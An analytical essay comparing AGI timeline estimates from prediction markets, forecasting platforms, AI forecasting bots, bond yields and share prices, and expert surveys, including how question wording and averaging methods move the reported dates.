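Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information, because it should only make prices more accurate. For example, traders could bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos didn't attend. The trades gave people who only read the price better information, at the expense of whoever sold No to the students.

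So far, insiders haven't scared other traders away from Kalshi. One objection to insider trading is that it does this, leaving a thinner and less accurate market. Bartlett and O'Hara found the most informed trading in contracts about a single company or person, but traders who posted offers there still earned more than twice as much per contract as in broader markets. Their gains from optimists who overpaid for Yes exceeded their losses to insiders.

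The argument about accuracy is weaker for AGI because of timing. The 13 accounts that bet on OpenAI's browser did so only hours before the launch. A price that becomes accurate the evening before an AGI announcement would be of little use to anyone choosing a career or drafting a law. Lab staff may have a better idea than outsiders of what AI will do by 2030, but they can't be sure, and a four-year wait gives them little reason to trade on what they know.

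An insider could also buy Yes on Polymarket and then cause the event by making the announcement as an official representative of the company. The market's small size limits the temptation. An insider who had spent $4,500 on Yes at an average of 20 cents would have made a profit of $18,000, which is trivial for an OpenAI executive. Contracts on product releases are more tempting, since traders bet nearly $10 million on a single OpenAI model, according to The Information.

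Company bans can also discourage legitimate bets. OpenAI's rule covers only confidential information, but an employee can't easily prove that a bet on AGI came from public sources, so a cautious one won't bet. The price then doesn't reflect the honest opinions of some of the best-informed people, and nobody outside can tell whether those opinions would have raised or lowered it.

### Forecasting without money

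Forecasting platforms don't tie up capital because forecasters stake no money. A Metaculus forecaster who thinks the chance is 3% can say 3%, regardless of interest rates. But she also has less reason to put in effort, especially on a question that may not settle for a decade.

A forecaster may make one forecast and never return to update it. Suppose 100 people have forecast a date for AGI, and news arrives that would make all of them expect it three years sooner. Sixty update and forty don't, and the forty old dates are all later than the sixty new ones. The median is then about the fiftieth of the sixty new dates, near the late end of that group, so it understates how much active forecasters have changed their minds. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

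Points, like dollars, may matter less after AGI arrives. A forecaster who expects to care less about her score if AGI arrives does best by reporting a lower probability of AGI than she believes. This pushes forecasts towards later dates, the opposite direction from the longshot bias. The effect is probably small, because few people who forecast as a hobby work out how much they will value their points in the future.

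Tournaments that give prizes only to the top few places encourage exaggeration, even when the scoring rule for each question rewards honesty. A contestant who agrees with everyone else that an event is 60% likely, and says so, will finish in the middle whatever happens. If she says 95% instead, she has a good chance of finishing near the top if the event occurs, and a bad score leaves her no worse off than a mediocre one.

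Forecasters on these sites also choose which questions to answer. People who expect AGI soon probably find questions about it more interesting, which would make the median forecast too early, but nobody can measure this from the forecasts alone. Self-selection might also make the forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that AI experts, including many people worried about AI safety, have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. A random sample of the public would be less biased towards enthusiasts but much less knowledgeable.

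Researchers have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median answer of another skilled group, so that they can be paid within weeks even on a question about 2050. The method works well if the easiest way to predict the other group's answer is to work out the truth. On AGI, forecasters in both groups could instead copy a well-known median and repeat any error in it.

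### AI forecasters and traders

AI systems could in principle correct many of these errors, since they don't get bored and can watch thousands of contracts at once. By mid-2026 the best of them were close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions, but probably still slightly behind.

Metaculus compared its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in each of four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals did better every time, although in one quarter the difference could have been chance. Bots have improved since then. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, the same bot was 40th, while two other bots from the spring's top ten were doing well again. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings, so a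 single placing is weak evidence of skill.

Astral Codex Ten also extrapolated from Metaculus's long-running comparison of AI models. It put the best specialised systems at about 31 points in July 2026, against 36 for the professionals. Bots were gaining roughly 0.9 points a month, a rate at which they would catch up around the end of the year. The estimate relies on an older finding that specialised software is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models, and it predates the release of GPT-6 Astra.

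Company founders make bolder claims. One told the blog's author that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The author believes him but offers no independent evidence, and founders whose systems lost everything are less likely to report it. If the claim is true, Kalshi had many badly priced contracts. The founder said his system had already taken most of the easy profits and that rivals were now competing for the rest. The biases that Bürgi and colleagues measured up to April 2025 may therefore already be smaller on contracts that settle soon.

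On scored platforms, AI systems could cheaply keep forecasts up to date. The blog's author paid $8 for a forecast from FutureSearch, another company in the field, and received it in five minutes. At that price, updating an AGI forecast every week for five years would cost about $2,100. The main problem is knowing whether to trust the forecasts. When he asked for the chance that the US and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He wasn't persuaded, because forecasters of any kind have little record on long-range and unusual events.

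Agreement between the two systems is also weaker evidence than agreement between two people. Companies usually build these forecasters on a few leading models, so the forecasters may share the same mistakes about AI. If many of them traded AGI contracts, the price could look stable and well supported while reflecting effectively one opinion.

AI traders don't remove the cost of waiting for a contract to settle. They may increase it, because a trader whose system makes large profits on contracts that settle this month gives up far more than 4% a year by buying No on AGI before 2030.

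## What interest rates and share prices imply about strong AI

Some economists think that anyone who buys a 30-year bond is in effect betting that AI won't transform the economy before the bond matures. If so, the bond market is a far larger bet on AI than any prediction market. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds at the end of 2022, some with 30 years to run. By June 2026, traders had exchanged $78,000 on Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement.

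Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 essay about "transformative AI", which is narrower than strong AI. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or kills everyone. Strong AI that added only half a percentage point to growth would hardly affect interest rates.

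### Why people who expect to be rich or dead save less

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be ten times richer in 2035, and no reason if they expect to be dead by then. If many people expect either outcome, they save less, and borrowers have to offer a higher real rate to attract lenders.

Suppose a woman lends a dollar for a year. If she is alive at the end of it, she gets back 1 + r dollars. If her consumption has grown by a fraction g and she has logarithmic utility, each of those dollars is worth 1/(1 + g) as much to her as a dollar today. Let d be her risk of dying and ρ her impatience, the rate at which she discounts the future merely because it is later. She is indifferent between lending and spending when (1 + r)(1 − d) = (1 + ρ)(1 + g). For small numbers this is approximately r = ρ + d + g. People differ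 in how quickly a dollar loses value to them as they get richer, so the general version multiplies growth by a number for aversion to uneven consumption:

r = impatience + yearly risk of death + (aversion × growth).

Logarithmic utility is an aversion of 1, which the table assumes.

| Expectation | Impatience | Yearly risk of extinction | Growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
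| Ordinary growth with a high risk of extinction | 1% | 10% | 2% | About 13% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 0% | 30% | About 31% |

Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues used had never been above 5%.

### What bond prices implied at the end of 2022

In autumn 2021 the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Buyers accepted losing about 70% of their money's purchasing power by the 2070s. Anyone who expected strong AI to have killed them or made them very rich by then would have had little reason to buy it.

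Investors are uncertain about AI, so Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. The economy grows at 1.8% until it arrives. It then has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30%. They used the model to calculate how much different timelines should have raised the 30-year real interest rate at the end of 2022.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
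|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| About 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

In every row, the rise is close to the average yearly chance that AI arrives. A 50% chance within five years, for example, is about 13% a year. The two are close because a dollar in 2052 is worth almost nothing to the bondholder if AI has arrived, whether it has made her rich or killed her, so she treats its arrival much like a default by the government. The chance that AI causes extinction therefore makes little difference. With the third row's timeline, changing it from 0% to 100% raises the model's real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

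The actual 30-year real rate was 1.6%, but the model gives 2.8% even with no chance of AI arriving, which is 1.2 points too high. That error is larger than the whole effect of a 20% chance of AI by 2043, so the model can't be used to distinguish that timeline from no AI at all. The actual rate is much better evidence against a 50% chance by 2032. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years, and that prices didn't seem to reflect high odds of transformative AI even within 30 to 50 years. If forecasters with short timelines were right, they could make a lot of money by betting against bonds.

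### Do real rates follow growth and risk?

The argument depends on real rates rising when people expect growth. Economists had found only a weak or even negative relationship, but most had to estimate expected inflation from past data. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure the real rate more directly. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the graphs provide less evidence than their number of points suggests. The 2023 paper added professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries, with similar results. But expected growth was nowhere near 30% in any country in these data.

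There is almost no direct evidence on how expecting extinction affects saving and investment, but studies of individuals support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. By contrast, people may save more to prepare for a disaster they expect to survive, which would lower interest rates.

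### Better goods and unequal gains

Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the same ones. Televisions, for example, have become better as well as cheaper. If AI leads to valuable new goods, such as a drug that adds decades of healthy life, a dollar may be worth more in 2040 than today, even to someone much richer. People would then save more to buy them, and interest rates would fall.

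Chow and colleagues accept that this can happen. The appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper lists models with a growing variety of goods among those in which faster growth needn't raise real rates, as Andrews and Farboodi note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026). But with 30% growth and an aversion of 1, the new goods would have to make each dollar about 30% more useful every year just to cancel the effect of people getting richer.

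Another objection is that AI might enrich only a few people, leaving everyone else with as much reason to save as before. The 2023 essay argues that interest rates depend most on people with a lot of wealth, so a rich minority's reluctance to save would still raise them. It also argues that an economy couldn't grow by 30% without broad benefits.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models of unequal gains, and they give opposite results. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI takes over all human work, and each household's share of the resulting income depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate capital beforehand. A household that lends money gives up capital, and with it part of its share of that future income, so it demands a high interest rate.

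In Maresca's model, if households get AI labour in proportion to their wealth, one-year real interest rates start at about 10% using timelines from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and 16% using those from Metaculus. Without the resulting race to build up wealth, both rates are about 3%. If the model were right, the low rates of 2022 would be even stronger evidence that investors didn't expect transformative AI soon. But the model also has households saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme.

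Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes his later model. In it, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI could shift wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds might lose their wages and so want to save more, even as the economy boomed.

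The later model seems the more serious problem for Chow and colleagues because its result doesn't depend on absurd savings rates. If even the direction of the effect depends on who owns the AI, a low real rate is weak evidence that investors don't expect strong AI. These objections don't affect the extinction half of the argument, since savings would be useless if everyone died.

### Whether investors would correct the price

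One reader of the essay doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind, and a price can't reflect information that nobody has used. Chow and colleagues think it unlikely that skilled investors would overlook such a profitable error, and give examples of prices reflecting information early. In 1954, after the US announced hydrogen bomb tests, lithium producers' shares rose 461%. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from the rise that the bombs used lithium, a fact that was still secret.

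A trader who guessed right about lithium made money quickly, but one who is right about AI in 2040 may wait years for anyone to agree. One commenter said that plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, but another pointed out that the firm doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. The claim that investors haven't considered AI is harder to defend now that the bond manager PIMCO has published *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, which argues that AI may lower real rates over the medium term because people would save more as a precaution and expect the government's finances to improve.

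An investor who thinks real rates are too low can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back for less if rates rise. For each percentage point that rates rise, a bond's price falls by roughly 1% for each year of its "duration", the average time investors wait for its payments. A fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% if rates rose three points. Chow and colleagues estimated that the same rise would be worth at least $1 trillion across long-term US government bonds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said publicly that he made this kind of bet.

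They acknowledge that such bets are risky. Rates could fall first and force the investor to close her position at a loss, or an AI could kill everyone before other investors changed their minds. She could also win for reasons unrelated to AI. The 30-year real rate rose two points during 2022, enough to cut the price of a 20-year-duration bond by around 40%, but they attribute this mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

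Believers in strong AI could instead borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now, as in the private loans between believers and sceptics. This pays off even if the market never corrects. But few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government, so bond yields might change little even if many believers did this.

### Bond yields around model releases

The level of real rates depends on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi instead looked at how yields changed when AI companies released new models. The first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found that yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument suggests they would rise if the releases made transformative AI seem closer.

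The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured yields around them. After allowing for the many bonds tested, changes as extreme as the real ones had about a 4% chance of occurring by luck in the 15 trading days before and after a release. The chance was 13% over 30 days either side, which is less convincing.

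They also divided the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around each one. The fall in yields was statistically significant only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, when forecasters had apparently received good news about progress.

In the simplest economic model, each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in that chance adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start out believing the chance was at least 2.9% a year, unless other news kept raising it between releases. That is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real interest rate of only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

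Andrews and Farboodi consider the figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. One, from Maresca, is that AI makes bond buyers poorer. Another is that AI makes rich people richer, and they save more of their money. AI might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against a US default didn't show a clear pattern around the releases.

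The same fall in yields has led people to opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) concluded that markets do not. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously, because AI model releases affect bonds with no direct connection to AI.

There is also evidence that these yields don't measure the date of AGI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Yields typically fell by about a tenth of a point around 24 closed releases and rose by about as much around 23 open ones, so the combined effect was roughly zero. Metaculus dates for AGI had moved similarly around both kinds, so yields should have moved in the same direction around both if they were tracking those dates. The paper also found no meaningful difference between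 releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, although its sample ended in August 2025.

He suggests that investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but warns that release dates might coincide with other market news. Neither study is a reliable guide to what investors think about AGI, because there were so few releases and many were only weeks apart.

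### Real yields and the AGI claims of September 2026

US real interest rates had risen three to four percentage points since 2021, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In early 2022 the 10-year real rate was below −1% and the 30-year rate was about −0.4%. If both rates rose by that much, long real yields were around 2% to 3.5% in September 2026.

The 30-year rate may therefore have risen by one or two points since Chow and colleagues wrote their essay. Even if AI explained a full two-point rise, their model would imply only about a 2% chance of transformative AI each year, or a 50% chance within roughly 35 years. The median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system is 2030. The rate rise and this forecast are compatible if investors expect strong AI to raise growth only modestly.

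Halperin attributes part of the rise to investment by the largest technology companies, which he puts at around 2% of US GDP a year. Companies that need this much money for data centres can push up interest rates even if nobody expects strong AI. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates, so investors who expected growth of 10% would push real rates to around 10%. He told Roytburg that the release of GPT-6 Astra had added little to rates.

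Share prices reacted more visibly to Huang's post that AGI had arrived, but in different directions. On 8 September, the first trading day after the post, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15% and SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. Huang's own company, Nvidia, fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors were buying shares in companies tied to OpenAI because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead, and that they tend to sell Nvidia shares to pay for such purchases. Astra had been out since 3 September, so that day's price changes can't measure its full effect.

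### Share prices and the date of AGI

Halperin finds share prices very hard to use as a measure of expectations about AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading labs, were still private in September 2026. Competition could also keep AI companies' profits modest even if their products transformed the economy, because most of the benefit might go to customers. A higher risk of extinction would lower share prices too, so the effects of good and bad news about AI could cancel out.

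Faster growth can lower share prices even if it brings no danger, because higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today. Ignoring risk, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by r − g, where g is the dividend's growth rate. Suppose dividends grow with the economy, impatience is 1% and aversion is 2. With 2% growth, the real rate is 5% and the share is worth about 33 times its dividend. With 30% growth, the real rate is 61% and the multiple falls to about three. If aversion is 1 instead, the share is worth 100 times its dividend in both cases, so its price contains no information about growth. An AI company's shares could still rise, because its profits might grow much faster than the economy.

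Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a clear pattern around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. A high share price is also compatible with very different arrival dates for strong AI. At a 4% discount rate, a dollar of profit in 2030 has the same value today as $1.48 in 2040, so investors could pay the same price for an AI company whether they expected moderate profits soon or larger ones ten years later. Nvidia's shares could be worth a high price even if AGI never arrives, since the company already earns $96 billion a quarter in revenue, mostly from selling chips to companies trying to build AGI.

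## How expert surveys compare with markets and bets

Economists need a model of how people save to infer a date for strong AI from bond yields, whereas a survey organiser can ask people for the date directly. But the year reported in newspapers also depends on who is asked, how the question is worded and how thousands of answers are combined, and some of these choices move the year by decades.

### How a survey produces a date

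AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, drawn from two leading venues for AI research. The October 2023 survey added four more venues and had 2,778 participants, all of whom had recently published at one of the six. Adding venues made little difference to the results, since respondents from the four new ones held similar opinions to the rest.

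The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and should consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They should assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answers are conditional forecasts. A researcher who fears a war that would stop AI research for ten years should leave that risk out of her answer, whereas a forecaster on Metaculus should include it.

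AI Impacts gives half of its survey respondents three probabilities and asks how many years it will take for an event to reach each one. It gives the other half three periods and asks for the probability that the event happens within each. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median raw answers from 2023 for high-level machine intelligence.

| Asked for a number of years | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
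|---|---|---|---|
| Until a 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| Until a 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| Until a 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

Researchers thought there was an even chance by 2043 according to the second column, and by 2063 according to the fourth. AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the form of the question. It isn't clear why the form matters so much. Perhaps asking for a year assumes there is one, while someone asked for a probability can easily answer zero.

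The organisers then fit a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three answers and average the curves year by year. The average curve reaches 50% after 17 years for the people who gave years, 34 years for those who gave probabilities, and 24 years (2047) for everyone together.

The gap was similar a year earlier. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the two figures are 29 and 46 years.

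### All tasks and all occupations

Some respondents got a different question, about the "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates given for the two questions have never been close, although they should be, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
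|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents give later dates in the question on occupations than in the question on tasks. They point out that only the question on tasks mentions disruption to science, and that the question on occupations comes after several others. Respondents first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads them to choose a later date.

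On an exchange, traders who believed the two events were the same could profit from a gap this large, and their trades would narrow it. Nobody can trade against a survey, so the inconsistency has lasted eight years.

Grace and colleagues also tried an indirect method. They asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and assumed progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far below the 93 for all occupations, although reaching human level in one area is easier than either.

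### What the averaging adds

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the method of averaging matters a lot. Suppose five experts give strong AI a 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 94% chance of arriving by 2040. The median is 10%, but the two highest answers pull the mean up to 34%. For a late year, low answers pull the mean below the median. If the five give 10%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100% for 2100, the median is 95% and the mean is about 73%.

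A curve made from means therefore rises early and then flattens out. AI Impacts used means, and its curve for all tasks reaches 20% in 2031 but doesn't reach 80% until 2110. Adamczewski used medians instead, and merged the answers on tasks and occupations into one estimate. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

The same answers can therefore yield 2047 or 2073. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence that merging the two questions is an improvement. He thinks the most useful change is to show how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of the event happening by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

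He also criticises the curve fitting. A gamma curve can match two points exactly but usually not three, and the organisers' method sometimes ignored the third. For example, one respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Errors like this mostly cancel out, and more flexible curves barely changed the combined result.

### The survey of December 2024

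AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580.

A low response rate biases a survey's forecast date only if people's views affect whether they reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 round, Paul Christiano considered how large such a bias could be for questions about extinction risk. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, and 20% of researchers were worried, about 40% of respondents would be. The same arithmetic applies to dates. If people who expect strong AI soon are twice as likely to reply, and half the respondents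 expect it by some year, then only a third of the people invited expect it by then.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were likelier than others to answer their survey, and found that most replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics they could observe, but people who didn't reply may still have held different opinions. Katja Grace complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey method.

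The choice of whom to invite is a clearer problem. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues it uses. According to Portfolio, the organisers think that staff at those companies are probably under-represented. These staff have seen unreleased models and also have a financial interest in AI, so having too few of them could bias the date either way.

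### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, surveys the same panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters about every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

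The panel defines AGI in unusual detail, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same post describes AGI differently, as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

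The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming it happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Neither 2050 nor 2047 is a median date in the sense used for Ana and Ben, because both leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Let F(t) be the probability that AGI has arrived by year t, given that it arrives before 2100. The unconditional probability is 0.8 × F(t), and this reaches 50% when

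F(t) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%.

The unconditional median is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution. For the experts, this is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so a straight line between them gives roughly 2057. Their unconditional chance by 2050 is 40%. The superforecasters' median also moves later than 2047, but calculating how much later would require their 75% point.

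This calculation is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Still, a newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI by 2050" gives a date about seven years earlier than the experts' median.

Like Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement, the panel's question is settled by what people say about AI, although the panelists are experts with no product to sell. If AGI arrived in 2045 and most panelists took three years to accept it, the correct answer would be 2048.

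The Institute itself once missed this distinction. An earlier round asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert predicted 23%, and the Institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress. But someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and equally certain that those panelists will be wrong. The Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

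The Institute has had a similar dispute with Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters. In February 2026 the Institute summarised superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them on its forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects to the description of them as "bullish" and says that the full report is much more nuanced than the summary.

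### The dates side by side

In 2022 the Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the dates they chose for advanced AI. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks nobody trained it to do. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer falls in about 2029.

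| Source | Event | Who answered | When | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | Advanced AI | Superforecasters | 2022 | 2060 |
| Hadshar | Advanced AI | Experts | 2022 | 2046 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Portfolio | The same | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Portfolio | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, from the same sample | December 2024 | 2098 |
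| Metaculus | First general AI: one system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | Site users | February 2025 or somewhat earlier | April 2030 |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | Traders | April 2026 | After 2029, if ever |
| Manifold | Copy of the Metaculus question on the first general AI | 23 traders | April 2026 | May 2036 (an average) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
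| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, without the condition | Experts | April–May 2026 | About 2057 (calculated above) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, given that it happens before 2100 | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | Site users | June 2026 | February 2033 |
| Playtech | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 103 researchers | October 2026 | About 2029 |
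| Metaculus | First weakly general AI: one system passes four easier tests | About 1,800 site users | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | About 1,900 site users | October 2026 | November 2030 |

The large surveys and panels mostly give dates in the 2040s and 2050s, while the platforms give dates around 2030. The small Cybernews poll is closer to the platforms.

### Is the gap just a matter of old data?

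AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest survey, and AI changed a lot in that time. Metaculus forecasters can revise their forecasts the same evening something new happens, and professional forecasters can be nearly as quick. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

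Delay is the easiest explanation to test, because we can compare forecasts made at about the same time. The AI researchers who answered in December 2024 had a 50% date of 2042. The closest available Metaculus forecast, from early 2025, was April 2030, about twelve years earlier, though both groups had seen nearly the same models. For the Institute's experts, who answered in spring 2026, the gap is about 24 years if we compare their unconditional date with the Metaculus forecast from June.

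The surveys' age matters to anyone using them today. Between June and October 2026, Metaculus's forecast date for the first general AI moved more than two years earlier, and the Institute's experts had answered before then. If their estimate has moved as much, their date is now around 2055, still far from 2030.

Panelists may also be slow to change their minds, even when asked again. The Institute asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 on average, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, both small changes in the direction of the platforms. About three quarters of all participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

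### How much is due to wording

The randomised questions in the AI Impacts surveys show that wording can easily produce a gap this large. In 2023, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the predicted wait from 17 years to 34. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added 69 years. These are the best-measured effects in the comparison because respondents were assigned questions at random.

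It is hard to say how much of the gap between the surveys and the platforms comes from the form of the question. An exchange contract with a deadline resembles a survey question that asks for the probability of strong AI by a given year. Such questions tend to produce later dates than questions that ask for a year, so traders might give later dates for that reason alone. On Metaculus, a forecaster can see both the years and the probabilities as she draws her curve. Members of the Institute's panel give a probability for 2100 and then a year. Counting only the researchers who gave years moves the 2023 survey's date from 2047 to 2040, which would close some but not all of the gap with Metaculus.

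The definitions differ too. A system could pass all four tests in the harder Metaculus question and still be far from doing every task better and more cheaply than people. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi calls the second standard "a very high bar" and notes that it covers physical as well as intellectual work. A machine would have to install wiring in an old house for less than an electrician charges. A reasonable person could expect that to come ten years after a successful Turing test.

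The 2022 tournament suggests that the same group's forecasts can change a lot with the definition of AI. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, but on a differently worded question they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, according to Hadshar. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

But a stricter definition doesn't always come with a later date. The Institute's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' experts, even though the Institute's definition of AGI looks easier to meet in two respects: it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person. The panel's rule that half its members must agree may explain part of the difference, as may the AI Impacts survey's assumption that nothing disrupts science. The two groups of experts may also simply disagree about AI.

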